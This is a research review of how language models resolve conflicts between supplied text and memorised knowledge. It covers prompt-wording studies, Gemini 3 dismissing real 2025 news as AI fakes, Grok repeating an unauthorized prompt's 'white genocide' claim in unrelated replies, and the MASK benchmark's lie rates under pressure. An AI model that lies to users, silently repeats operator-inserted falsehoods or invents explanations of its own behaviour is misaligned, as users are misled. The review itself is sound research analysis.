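The models' written reasoning changed less than their answers did. In a follow-up, *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) compared the step-by-step reasoning of eight model configurations on obscure questions where a model had answered one way in a conversation and the opposite way under the own-knowledge prompt. Asked about Tsutomu Seki, with a false source calling him a politician, Claude listed the same three facts both times: he is a Japanese astronomer, he co-discovered a comet in 1965 and he teaches the guitar. It accepted the false claim, at least in part, in the conversation and rejected it under the own-knowledge prompt. Across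 71 such pairs, the reasoning was almost as similar as when the model gave the same answer twice (0.784 against 0.817 on a scale where unrelated questions scored 0.140). The instruction seems to have changed which answer the model gave more than which facts it could recall, although similar wording is only indirect evidence of what happens inside a model.

Allowing a model to use its memory works much less well than telling it to. *Don't Pick a Winner* reports a test of two open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, on between 265 and 296 questions they could answer without context. The prompt allowed them to use their own knowledge, but the context contained a wrong fact. Qwen answered 8.2% of the questions correctly and mostly copied the error, while Llama answered 12.0% correctly and mostly declined to answer.

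Lai and Huang's Verify prompt combined a request to check the passage with a rule that put the passage first. When they tested the rule without the check on 902 questions about later events, models adopted more false answers than under the basic prompt. Adding the check brought the rate back down in all five models, so the rule was the harmful part, at least on those questions. On earlier events, Verify did most of its harm on questions the model could answer correctly without the passage. GPT-5.1's rate of adopting false answers rose by 37.3 points on those questions and by 13.9 points on the rest. Jeripity Venkata suggests protecting models from planted text with a system prompt that tells them to check claims against their own knowledge. For that to work, the prompt would have to give that knowledge priority.

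### Four kinds of task

Sun and colleagues built the choice of source into the task. In one of their examples, the question is what most residents of Kodimunai, a fishing village in India, do for a living. The model's remembered answer is fishing, but according to a passage that contradicts it, they work in IT, medicine, engineering and trading.

| Knowledge the task needs | Instruction in brief | Correct response |
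|---|---|---|
| None | Copy the sentence that answers the question | The passage's sentence about IT and medicine |
| Context | Answer strictly from the passage | IT, medicine, engineering and trading |
| Memory | Ignore the passage and answer from your own belief | Fishing |
| Both | Combine your knowledge with a source that may be unreliable | Both answers |

The study tested GPT-5.2 and five small open-weight models. After a check of what each model knew, 7,250 questions remained for GPT-5.2 and only 177 for the smaller of the two OLMo 2 models. Each question had an agreeing passage, a plausible contradiction, the same contradiction with reasons added, and an implausible contradiction. In one implausible passage, the United States Navy adopted the Whitehead torpedo in 1752, before the United States existed.

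The F1 scores for Qwen2.5-14B show the pattern. F1 gives partial credit for partly correct responses, on a scale up to 100.

| Task | Agreeing passage | Plausible contradiction | Plausible, with reasons | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4 | 79.5 | 82.8 | 81.2 |
| Context | 90.5 | 73.2 | 90.5 | 44.0 |
| Memory | 86.9 | 32.0 | 9.0 | 55.1 |
| Both | 89.9 | 62.7 | 63.7 | 61.1 |

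Conflict made no real difference to copying. On the memory task, all six models did better against an implausible contradiction than a plausible one, but they did best when the passage matched their parametric knowledge. On the context task, the effect of plausibility varied by model. Qwen2.5-14B was much worse at reporting implausible claims than plausible ones, while Mistral-7B and the smaller OLMo 2 were better at it.

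When the task called for both sources, the five open models almost never gave both answers to a plausible contradiction, and at most 2.1% of their responses were exactly right. These scores overstate the failure, because the prompt warned that the source might be unreliable and asked for the *most common* occupation. It was sensible for a model to weigh the two answers and choose one, but doing so earned only partial credit.

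### Reasons and repetition

The added reasons supported the false answer. In the passage about Kodimunai, they were rising education and better links to nearby cities, which had supposedly drawn people away from fishing. Such reasons improved the scores of four of the five open models on the context task, but lowered the scores of all five on the memory task, even though the models were told to ignore the passage. Qwen2.5-14B's memory score fell from 32.0 to 9.0.

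Reasons also make a passage longer. To separate the effect of the reasons from that of length, Sun and colleagues repeated the plain contradiction until it was about as long as the version with reasons. The repetition helped on the context task about as much as the reasons did and hurt less on the memory task. However, the models favoured whichever answer appeared more often. When the model received one agreeing and one contradicting passage, repeating the contradicting one raised the share of errors in which the model gave only the contradicting answer from about 23% to 48%.

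Firmer instructions didn't solve the problem. The wording ranged from "Try to answer based on" through a neutral version to "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". With the strictest wording, Mistral-7B's average score rose from 46.5 to 49.5, but the smaller OLMo 2 model's fell from 44.5 to 30.8. The differences between tasks and types of passage stayed much the same.

### Models as judges

Researchers often use one model to grade another. They give the judge a question, the reference answer and a reply, and ask whether the reply matches the reference. This is a context task, because the judge should apply the reference answer even if its parametric knowledge is more accurate.

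Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o and two people grade the same 50 replies. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.90 between the two people and 0.79 between GPT-4o and the people. One disagreement involved a question about whether you can treat a toothache at home. The reference answer was yes, and the reply repeated the passage's advice, which included using motor oil. GPT-4o marked the reply wrong because the advice was dangerous, although its instructions told it not to check facts. This is a small sample, but *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports the same failure in question answering, where judges often depart from a reference answer that contradicts their parametric knowledge.

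GPT-5.2 had the steepest fall on the memory task, but this doesn't support the researchers' suspicion that stronger models may be worse judges. GPT-5.2 gave the passage too much weight on that task, while a judge that overrules the reference answer gives that answer too little.

The bias also matters for conflict experiments because several use a model to sort the replies. A second model can check the grades, as in FutureBench, but two models that learned the same facts could make the same mistakes. Matching text with a program, as in the preprint, avoids this bias but misses short names and unusual phrasing.

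### Conclusions that both studies support

The same model can follow or reject the same false text depending on what the prompt asks for. Both studies found this, with different questions, different formats and almost entirely different models. A context-following rate therefore means little without the instruction that produced it. The 97% to 99% rate for a lone sentence is best read as how often three models follow the context when the prompt doesn't tell them which source to trust.

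Both also found that models told to rely on memory often still use the text, especially when the text is plausible or the fact is obscure. Their results differ on how far this applies to the best models. GPT-5.2's accuracy in Sun and colleagues' memory task fell to 33.7% with a plausible contradiction, while GPT-5.5 repeated the false sentence in about 5 of 100 replies. GPT-5.5 may be better at following such instructions. But it also saw one false sentence instead of a passage, wrote its answer freely instead of choosing from a list that included the false answer, and was warned that the document might contain errors.

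When told to use only the document, the preprint's models complied almost perfectly, while the models Sun and colleagues tested still drew on memory. The choice of questions could explain much of this difference. Sun and colleagues kept only facts on which the model had a clear answer, whereas the model had got about half of the preprint's questions wrong. A model with no firm answer is more likely to follow the document.

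## Gemini 3 and the year 2025

In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 rejected true text about the current year. In most of the experiments discussed so far, the risk was instead that a model would accept false text.

### The conversation

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, had access to Gemini 3 a day before Google released it on November 18, 2025. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reproduces his account on X. TechCrunch's report, which BusinessGhana republished, adds some of the model's replies.

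Karpathy told the model that it was November 17, 2025, and it replied that he was trying to trick it. He gave it news articles, images and Google search results, and it dismissed them all as fakes made with generative AI. It listed "dead giveaways" in genuine Wikipedia entries and pointed to tiny details in thumbnails as signs that they were AI-generated.

Karpathy then realised that he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. Once he did, the model searched the web and reversed its position. "My internal clock was wrong," it wrote. It confirmed headlines that he had already shown it, including one about Warren Buffett's last big investment before retirement, and apologised for "gaslighting" him. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, the model also explained that its training data ended in 2024. That is plausible, but the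 model wrote it after reading the search results and may have guessed an explanation that fitted them.

The episode may not be a pure context-memory conflict. Karpathy thought he had an early version with a "stale system prompt". If that prompt contained an old date, the model was following one part of its context over another.

The refusal is still striking because, in Jeripity Venkata's results, an earlier Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abandoned what it knew about a famous film or book more than nine times in ten when given a single false sentence. One difference is that a belief about the date also affects whether the evidence seems genuine. A model that is wrong about a film's director can still accept that a document naming someone else is genuine. But if a model believes the year is 2024, an article from November 2025 can't be genuine, so every article that could correct the model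 looks like a forgery.

### An earlier case with the reasoning visible

Gemini 2.5 had made the same mistake in April 2025. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user fixing a script noticed that the model's reasoning attributed the 2025 dates in the script's output to his computer's clock. He told the model that it was April 3, 2025. Its reasoning then listed four explanations: a typo (rated most likely), an honest mistake about the year, a test, and a wrong computer clock. It did not consider that he might be right. The model replied that the date was April 3, 2024, "according to my internal system clock", although language models have no such clock.

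Others in the thread described similar trouble. One checked his network for a date fault because the model's replies kept attributing the problem to one. Another sent a picture from his security camera and, by playing along, got the model to respond as if he were sending information from 2025 back to April 2024. The last poster explained that Gemini's consumer website has tools for finding the date, while AI Studio, Google's site for developers, has none switched on by default.

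### Why the last year of training looks like the present

People always use a model after its training cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that the release date is a strict upper bound on the cutoff, because the weights normally don't change after release. But the training text was written before the cutoff, and the most recent of it treats the cutoff year as the present.

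Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured which year models treat as the present. They gave a model the words "In 1960 there", varied the year, and compared the probabilities of "was" and "were" as the next word with those of "is", "are" and "will". The model's implied current year is the first year in which the present and future forms are more probable. For 13 models without post-training, this year was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training data. The researchers also counted how often years appeared with each tense in the training text of one open model, OLMo 2. The counts switched from past to present at nearly the same year as the model did.

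A model's answer to "What year is it?" has a different origin. Before post-training, OLMo 2 gave scattered answers. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example replies, it settled on 2023, the most common year in those examples. When the researchers added 200 to every year in the examples, the model answered 2223.

The researchers trained a small version of OLMo 2 with the year in the system prompt. When they changed that year, the model stated the new year correctly in 94.6% of 351 tests, but the year implied by its verb tenses changed in only 1.7%. In newer open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 families, the implied year matched the prompt in at most 53.3% of tests. A model can therefore state the right date while still treating recent months as the future.

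Another forum post, *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues*, describes something similar. While reviewing a long document, the model correctly gave the date as April 3, 2025, but then objected that the document described the Southern California fires of January 2025 as a past event. One example can't show that the cause was the same, and van Adrichem and colleagues tested only open models. They also cite a report by the developer Simon Willison that Nano Banana, Google's image model, placed December 2024 in the future although its documented cutoff was June 2025. A mistaken date can therefore affect even events that the training data should cover.

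This seems to conflict with FutureBench, in which models readily accepted passages about events after their cutoffs, whether the passages were true or false. The difference is whether the model's weights already contain a competing answer. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) classes facts dated after the cutoff as ones for which a model has no prior belief to overcome. That is true of the winner of a recent election, but for today's date the model does have a competing answer, the year in which its training text ended.

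### How good evidence can fail to persuade

Bayes' rule shows how a model could reject good evidence even if it weighs that evidence correctly. Suppose a user shows the model several articles dated November 2025, and the model considers three explanations. The numbers in this example are all invented.

| Explanation | Chance that the user would show such articles | Prior A | After the articles | Prior B | After the articles |
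|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is 2025 and the articles are real | 50% | 0.1% | 3.8% | 80% | 99.4% |
| It is 2024 and the user is testing or tricking the model | 25% | 5% | 95.5% | 1% | 0.6% |
| It is 2024 and nothing unusual is happening | 0.01% | 94.9% | 0.7% | 19% | Under 0.01% |

Each result is the prior times the chance of seeing the articles, divided by the sum of the three products. For 2025 under prior A, this is

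0.001 × 0.5 / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.25 + 0.949 × 0.0001) = 0.0005 / 0.0131 ≈ 3.8%

Even under prior A, the articles make 2025 about 38 times as probable as before and nearly rule out an ordinary day in 2024. But a trick was 50 times as likely as 2025 before the articles, and the articles are half as likely given a trick as given 2025, so a trick is still 25 times as likely. Further articles would add little, because someone who can fake three articles can probably fake ten.

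Prior B accounts for the fact that people use a model only after its release, often a year or more after its training text ends. With this prior, the same articles are enough to establish that the year is 2025. Most of the improvement comes from the changed estimate of the date, since a model that put 80% on 2025 and kept the full 5% on a trick would still reach 97%. The model can therefore improve without becoming more trusting, which would also make it easier to mislead with planted text.

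Suppose the model in the example also has a search tool. The user doesn't control what a search returns, so results full of pages from November 2025 are much harder to explain as a trick. Suppose that such results are certain if it is 2025 and have a 1 in 200 chance if the user is tricking the model. Under prior A, the odds of 2025 against a trick rise from 1:25 to 8:1, a probability of about 89%, and the model changes its mind, as Gemini 3 did. If the model instead thinks that a tester could simulate the search half of the time, the odds reach only 2:25, or about 7%.

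A language model may not carry out any such calculation, and Karpathy's conversation doesn't show that Gemini 3 did. But the reasons Gemini 3 gave him fit the pattern, as does Gemini 2.5's list of explanations, which left out the true one.

### Doubt that stays in the reasoning

After the release, some users found that Gemini 3 answered questions about recent events correctly with search on, but still rejected the search results in its visible reasoning. In February 2026, one user asked who led the Department of War. Gemini 3 correctly named Pete Hegseth, but reasoned that the 2026 dates in the search results suggested "alternate reality or satire". For a question about the vice president hosting a talk show from the White House, its reasoning described the results as "almost certainly simulated" and treated the correct date in the prompt, February 12, 2026, as further evidence of a test.

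The user reported that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, after spending a lot of time on what it treated as an elaborate hypothetical. One person chose these examples, so they don't show how often the model does this.

A context-following rate would count these replies as successes because they match the supplied text. Only the reasoning shows that the model took the scenario to be invented. A model that takes a news report for satire might summarise it accurately but give poor advice about what to do next. Testing this would require questions whose answers depend on the report being true.

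### What Google's researchers measured

Google DeepMind's interpretability team measured this doubt in an informal update, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning). The team calls the problem date confusion and counts it whenever Gemini's reasoning or answer expresses doubt that the year is 2026. The test has 800 prompts that ask for summaries of documents dated 2026, and an automated grader scores the replies.

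The team wanted to know which stage of training produces the doubt. It took Gemini 3 Flash as it was before post-training and fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts from the training set of Olmo 3, an open model that doesn't show date confusion. Every run used the same prompts, but the example replies came from different models. The fine-tuned model still doubted the date when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the replies, but not when the replies came from Olmo's own training set, which two other models had written. Results with replies from two further models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, fitted the same pattern.

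So a cutoff in the past is not enough to explain the doubt. The model had the same pre-training and the same cutoff in every run, and the example replies largely determined whether it expressed disbelief. The score counts only doubt that the model expresses, so a model that never questions the date might still treat last month as the future, as in the tests of verb tense.

In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, either the Gemini reply or the Olmo reply mentioned a date. In further runs, using Gemini's replies for those prompts alone was enough to produce date confusion, and using Olmo's replies for those prompts alone was enough to remove it. Yet deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. The team interprets this to mean that the doubt comes most strongly from replies about dates but also fits the rest of Gemini's replies, so it returns when the date examples are deleted.

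The problem may not be limited to Google's models. A reader of the Google DeepMind post ran a quick, informal test on two of the company's open Gemma models and on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, and found that the Gemma models disbelieved dates, but not much more than Qwen did. The reader asked for the 800 prompts to repeat the test properly.

In an earlier update, Google DeepMind reported that versions of Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro with only supervised fine-tuning behaved much like the finished products on a range of safety tests. The team said it planned to intervene at the fine-tuning stage, but did not mention date confusion specifically. Its experiments on date confusion suggest that replacing replies in which the model doubts the date works better than deleting them. This would mean training on examples in which the model sees a date later than its training text and treats it as normal.

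## Grok in May 2025: a system prompt the model contradicted in public

Gemini 3's disbelief about the date often appeared only in its reasoning, while its answers were correct. In May 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, disputed its operator's instruction in its answers. Users of Musk's social network X tag Grok in a post, and it replies publicly.

### The change and the replies

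At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. Late the next day, xAI said the change was unauthorized and had directed Grok to "provide a specific response on a political topic" (Arab News, *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial politics was 'unauthorized'*, 2025). The company blamed an employee but did not identify them, CNN reports. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop staff from changing them without review and monitor the replies around the clock.

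The topic was the unfounded claim that white South Africans, especially farmers, are victims of a genocide. Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'*, cite South African police data suggesting that farm attacks affect all racial groups and that theft is the usual motive. Grok had rejected the claim before. Gizmodo reports that when Musk complained in March that the media never mention white genocide, Grok replied that no trustworthy source supported him.

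On May 14, Grok brought up South Africa in replies to posts about other things. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show and asked "is this true?", and Grok answered with a paragraph about attacks on white farmers. When another user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok gave a number and then turned to South Africa. The Daily Beast reported that NBC News counted more than 20 such replies, and NBC DFW's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'* (2025) reported that CNBC got similar ones from several accounts. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes Grok apologising when users objected and then returning to the subject. The replies had largely stopped by May 15, and X appears to have deleted them.

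Golbeck concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response and made it appear more often than intended. Chatbot replies usually vary, she said, but these made nearly identical points.

Grok's replies were inconsistent about the claim. In the reply about HBO, Grok said that some people believe it and that courts and experts attribute the attacks to general crime, but that it was sceptical of both accounts. The Express Tribune reports that when a user asked in despair whether "we" were finished, Grok wrote that its creators had instructed it to treat the genocide as real and that the facts suggested a failure to address it, but that it remained sceptical. In a thread about Robert F. Kennedy Jr., Grok wrote, "I'm instructed to accept white genocide as real", and then that the truth was murky and it would need primary evidence, according to Thompson (2025). Later that day, Grok told users that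 the instruction conflicted with its design to give evidence-based answers, and cited a 2025 South African court ruling that called the claim imagined.

### Which parts of the account rest on Grok's word

Grok's explanations of its own behavior are unreliable, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it has any information about the cause. Its reports about its system prompt are a partial exception, since that text is in the context and the model can repeat it. The table separates the main claims by source.

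| Claim | Source | How far it is established |
|---|---|---|
| Grok raised white genocide in unrelated replies | Users' posts, Golbeck's and CNBC's own tests | Well documented |
| Someone changed the reply bot's prompt on May 14 to direct a response on a political topic | xAI | The company's account, which fits the timing of the replies |
| The prompt told Grok to accept the genocide as real and the song "Kill the Boer" as racially motivated | Grok | Fits xAI's account, but the exact wording is unconfirmed |
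| Musk was the likely source of the instruction | Grok | A guess from his public statements |
| The cause was a flaw in the training data | Grok, in a later reply | Contradicts xAI |

On May 14, Grok responded to CNBC that it "appears" to have received an instruction, citing posts on X and news reports about its own behaviour. Its answer was at least partly an inference from other people's speculation. By the next morning, its responses to CNBC contradicted this, denying that anyone had programmed it to discuss the subject. A later reply, quoted in The Present Age (2025), also denied any directive and blamed "an over-weighted subset of training data".

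The reply in the Kennedy thread is better evidence. The user had asked only whether Kennedy spreads misinformation, so Grok was not inventing an explanation to satisfy someone who wanted one. The reply also made the same two points as other replies, about the genocide and the song. But the replies were not independent if Grok could read its earlier ones on X. The Decoder shows a picture of the temporary prompt, but Grok produced that text too.

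Grok's scepticism may also have come from the prompt. The instructions that xAI published on May 15 include "You are extremely skeptical" and tell Grok not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. If those lines were already in the prompt on May 14, Grok may have been following them at the expense of another instruction when it gave replies such as "I'd need primary evidence". The Decoder suggests that a similar instruction could explain Grok's May 15 reply questioning the accepted figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, though xAI had not confirmed a connection.

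The court ruling is clearer evidence of a source outside the instructions, because a general order to be sceptical would not supply such a specific fact. Grok could have learned about the ruling in training or found it in posts and news reports, so the case is not purely a conflict between context and parametric knowledge.

Not every change in a chatbot's answers comes from its prompt. In February 2025, xAI blamed an unauthorized change for instructions that kept Grok from naming Musk and Donald Trump as sources of misinformation. The Decoder found that Grok's answers on that subject stayed softer after xAI removed those instructions.

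### Four responses to an instructed falsehood

Suppose a tea shop's chatbot has a system prompt that tells it to accept as fact that ginger tea cures flu. The model has learned otherwise, and a customer with flu asks what to buy.

| Response | Reply to the customer | Nearest case in Grok's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Comply silently | "Ginger tea. It cures flu." | No clear example |
| Comply and attribute the claim | "The shop tells me that ginger tea cures flu." | The reply about a failure to address the genocide, which also hedged |
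| Comply and dispute the claim | "My instructions are to say that ginger tea cures flu, but there is no good evidence for that." | The explanations that cited the court ruling |
| Refuse | "Tea won't cure flu, though it may soothe your throat." | A reply on the day of the incident that no credible evidence supports the claim |

A model that silently repeats the shop's false claim gives the customer no sign that anything is wrong. Attributing the claim to the shop lets the customer judge the shop's motives, and disputing it adds a reason for doubt. Refusing to repeat the claim keeps it out of the answer, but the customer doesn't learn that the shop tried to insert it.

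Grok's reply about HBO fits none of the rows. Grok raised the subject, presumably because of the changed prompt, but cited courts and experts against the claim and did not mention any instruction. A reply can assert a claim without disclosing where it came from, and vice versa.

Silent compliance is probably missing from the examples because people wouldn't have noticed it. Users took screenshots of replies that were off topic or mentioned instructions. If someone had asked Grok about South African farms and received a confident answer that accepted the claim, it would have looked like an ordinary opinion.

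Silent compliance is often the right response. If the shop's prompt gives its closing time as six and an old web page in the training text gives five, the customer only needs to hear "six". The shop is the authority on its own hours, but it has no special knowledge about flu. A model has to recognise the conflict before it can tell these cases apart.

### Whether models notice a conflict when someone asks

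Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, argued that when the context conflicts with a model's memory, the model should notice the conflict, locate it and give both answers rather than choose one for the user. They tested each of these abilities separately, mainly on GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

They first had the model write about 50 words on each of 9,083 subjects in 20 fields, from mathematics to music, and treated each paragraph as the model's parametric knowledge. In 3,080 of the paragraphs, a program then replaced a name, date, place or number with another from the same field. In the other 6,003, it replaced the subject itself, so that the paragraph described one thing under the name of another.

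In the first task, the researchers gave the model either the original or the altered paragraph and asked whether it conflicted with what the model knew. In the second, they added a question about either the altered detail or another part of the paragraph, and asked whether the paragraph and the model's knowledge conflicted on the answer. In the third, the model had to answer a question about the altered detail twice, once from the paragraph and once from its own knowledge.

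The table gives results for five ways of prompting GPT-3.5. The first two columns show F1, which combines the share of conflicts the model caught with the share of its reported conflicts that were real (1 is perfect).

| Prompt | Notices a conflict (F1) | Locates it (F1) | Gives both answers correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.25 | 0.24 | 3.1% |
| With worked examples | 0.52 | 0.54 | 28.5% |
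| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.78 | 0.52 | 47.3% |
| The model asks itself sub-questions first | 0.65 | 0.62 | 46.4% |
| Instructions written for each task | 0.80 | 0.54 | 56.9% |

When the researchers asked the question alone, the model noticed only 14.4% of the altered paragraphs and almost never raised a false alarm. It usually replied that there was no conflict. Reasoning step by step raised the share to 63.9%, so the model had much of the knowledge it needed but did not use it when it gave a bare yes or no. With instructions written for the task, it caught 72.8%. Assuming the test had equal numbers of altered and original paragraphs, those instructions also produced false alarms on about 9% of the originals.

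The phrasing of the question also affected the F1 score. With worked examples, the score was 0.53 when the researchers asked whether the paragraph conflicted with the model's parametric knowledge and 0.73 when they asked whether it was consistent with that knowledge. Fine-tuning on political science paragraphs raised the score on geology paragraphs to 0.95, but the score for locating the conflict reached only 0.75.

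The researchers tested GPT-4 only on the third task. It gave both answers correctly 5.7% of the time with the question alone and 65.6% of the time with its best prompt. With the question alone, it gave the paragraph's answer correctly 62.8% of the time and its own answer correctly 20.6% of the time, although the prompt had asked for both.

Some of the missed conflicts may not have been mistakes. Wang and colleagues assumed that the model's first paragraph reflected its parametric knowledge, but they acknowledged that it could contain inventions. If GPT-3.5 had guessed a date and the program changed it, the model could correctly report that the new date didn't conflict with its knowledge. Human checkers found perfectly clear conflicts in 96% of the items they examined for the first task and 83.5% for the second, but they were comparing paragraphs and could not see which facts the model had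 reliably stored.

The prompts in these tests also explicitly asked about conflict, which users seldom do in ordinary conversation. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* found that most responses don't flag a conflict without such a request. Newer models may still recognize a conflict but not answer accordingly. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, which studied disagreements between passages, found signs of "latent awareness" of the conflict inside models that still resolved it poorly. A later section reports how often models attribute a false fact to the prompt that supplied it.

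### Counting contradictions under pressure

A model that notices a falsehood may not dispute it when an operator wants it repeated. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 models in this situation with more than 1,500 cases. MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge.

Each case concerns a claim that can be checked, for example that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test has three steps.

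1. The researchers give the model a pressure prompt, in which a false statement would serve some goal. The model might, for instance, have to write a press statement for an organisation that the truth would embarrass.
2. They ask the model about the proposition three times in neutral prompts. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. If not, the model has no belief on that point.
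3. A second model reads each reply and records what it claims about the proposition, and a program compares the pressured claim with the belief. If the two differ, MASK counts a lie.

By this rule, a model has lied if it gives a rate above 5% in the neutral prompts and below 5% in the press statement, but not if it is sincerely wrong both times. This separates honesty from accuracy, which many earlier tests did not do.

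*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure. Five push the model to misreport well-known facts, invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, write disinformation on request, or stand by a falsehood it has already told. In the sixth, the system prompt privately gives the model some facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. The researchers skip the neutral questions for this kind because the context supplies both the truth and the motive to hide it.

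Of the ten models in the main table, Grok 2, an earlier xAI model, lied most often, in 63.0% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6%, while GPT-4o lied in 44.5% and DeepSeek-V3 in 53.5%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest. Training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty.

A model with a low lie rate can still fail to tell the truth in the other cases. No model was explicitly honest more than 46% of the time, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have evaded, refused or had no consistent belief in at least 27% of cases. The headline honesty score is one minus the lie rate, so it counts all of these cases as honest.

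The same scoring would not fully separate the four responses. Silently complying with the instruction about ginger tea would count as a lie, and denying that the tea cures flu would count as honest. "The shop tells me that ginger tea cures flu" would probably count as evasion, because the grading rules treat vague reports such as "some people say" as making no clear claim. MASK would then score that sentence the same as a reply that avoided the subject, although a customer would learn much more from it.

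In one attempt to reduce lying, the researchers added a line to the system prompt asking for honest and truthful answers, which raised the honesty score of Llama 2 7B by 12.2% and that of Llama 2 13B by 8.8%. Operators can therefore get somewhat more honest answers by asking for them, at least from models of that age. All of these results come from early 2025 or before, and none of the models is a current flagship, so the percentages are a poor guide to the models of 2026.

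### A lie or an assigned part

Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes and that the model makes intending others to believe it. MASK measures only whether the statement and the belief differ. The researchers wrote the intention into the scenarios, reasoning that a false press statement would mislead its readers.

One reply is that a model in such a scenario is only playing an assigned role. If a system prompt makes it a company's press officer, it may write what a press officer would write, much as a novelist writes a character's false alibi. On this view, the statement belongs to the character, so a mismatch with the model's neutral answer doesn't show that the model lied.

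The researchers tried to keep fiction out of the benchmark by excluding obvious role-play and silly requests, such as a demand to say that the Moon is made of cheese, and by avoiding invented-sounding names that would make a prompt look like a test. They also excluded prompts that claimed new evidence, because these could change what the model believes. However, a model can also play a realistic role, and the exclusions don't show how it treats a plausible one, such as speaking for a press office.

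They also checked whether GPT-4o would admit its lies. After each pressured reply, they sent a follow-up that invited the model to leave its persona and asked about its previous answer. The model's admissions and denials matched MASK's labels in 83.6% of cases, counting honest replies as well as lies. This makes it less likely that the pressure prompt had changed what the model believed, since the model could often still report that its statement was false. But the test can't distinguish lying from acting, because a model playing a role would also admit afterward that its lines were untrue.

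It is also unclear whether the neutral answer should count as the model's belief. The helpful assistant that answers a plain question is a product of post-training, so one could call it another role. Still, its answers agree across several wordings, and do so more often in larger models, and the most capable models' answers were mostly true. These are good reasons to treat the neutral answer as what the model knows, but weaker reasons to think that a prompt cannot temporarily change what the model believes, because MASK takes its neutral answers from separate prompts.

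In March and again on May 15, when Fortune reporters asked about it, Grok called the genocide claim unsupported, and MASK's method would record that as its belief. In the Kennedy thread, Grok reported an instruction to accept the claim but expressed doubt about it in the same reply, so the instruction hadn't fully replaced that belief. The doubt was weaker than in March, though. Grok had rejected the claim then, and by the time of the thread it was calling the truth murky. It's unclear from the replies whether the instruction had made Grok less certain or Grok was combining an order to accept the claim with an order to be sceptical of everything.

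## Attention heads that favour the context or the memorised answer

Grok's replies couldn't show whether the instruction in its prompt had weakened what the model had learned. Researchers who have a model's weights can examine the calculations behind a reply. Most have studied very simple conflicts in small models, typically with prompts like "The capital of Poland is London. What is the capital of Poland?"

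### One prompt through the network

A language model turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads add information from earlier tokens to the vectors of later ones. A feed-forward layer processes each vector separately and adds its result to that vector. According to earlier research, feed-forward layers hold much of the model's factual knowledge. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to give every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the more likely it is to be the next token.

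In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) traced such prompts through GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 48 layers and 1,200 attention heads. They switched off one part of the network at a time and measured how the probability of the answer changed. Their results suggest three stages.

1. In the early layers, feed-forward layers add learned information to the vector for each word, so the vector for "Poland" comes to contain facts about the country.
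2. Attention heads then carry the question to the final token, first the relation ("capital") and then the subject ("Poland").
3. In the later layers, heads at the final token collect an answer. Some extract "Warsaw" from the vector for "Poland", and others copy "London" from the false sentence.

The main evidence for the third stage comes from prompts that the model had answered from memory. The memorized answer became more probable when the researchers stopped the final token from attending to the false city, and less probable when they stopped it from attending to the country's name in the same sentence. So the false sentence, which mentions both Poland and London, helps both answers.

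The attention heads add their contributions to the final token's vector, where the two answers compete. Fouilhé and colleagues traced this competition through the layers of 31 models by converting the vector after each layer into logits, as if that layer were the last. In every model family, the logits for the memorised and supplied cities separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

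A model that gives its memorised answer may be copying it from the context. When Jin and colleagues put a true sentence ("The capital of Poland is Warsaw") before a false one, GPT-2 XL gave the true capital 97.6% of the time. It seemed to copy the answer from the true sentence and no longer extract it from the country's name. Chatbots from 2023 showed a much weaker preference for the memorised answer when they were given one passage supporting each answer, but the capitals test included only facts that the model had answered correctly.

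### How often a country appears in the training text

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, asked why models give the memorised capital for some countries and the one in the prompt for others. They paired 248 countries and territories with wrong capitals in 62,992 prompts and checked which city appeared in each reply. They mainly used Pythia because the models' training text, the Pile, is public, so they could count how often each country and city appeared in its 210 million documents.

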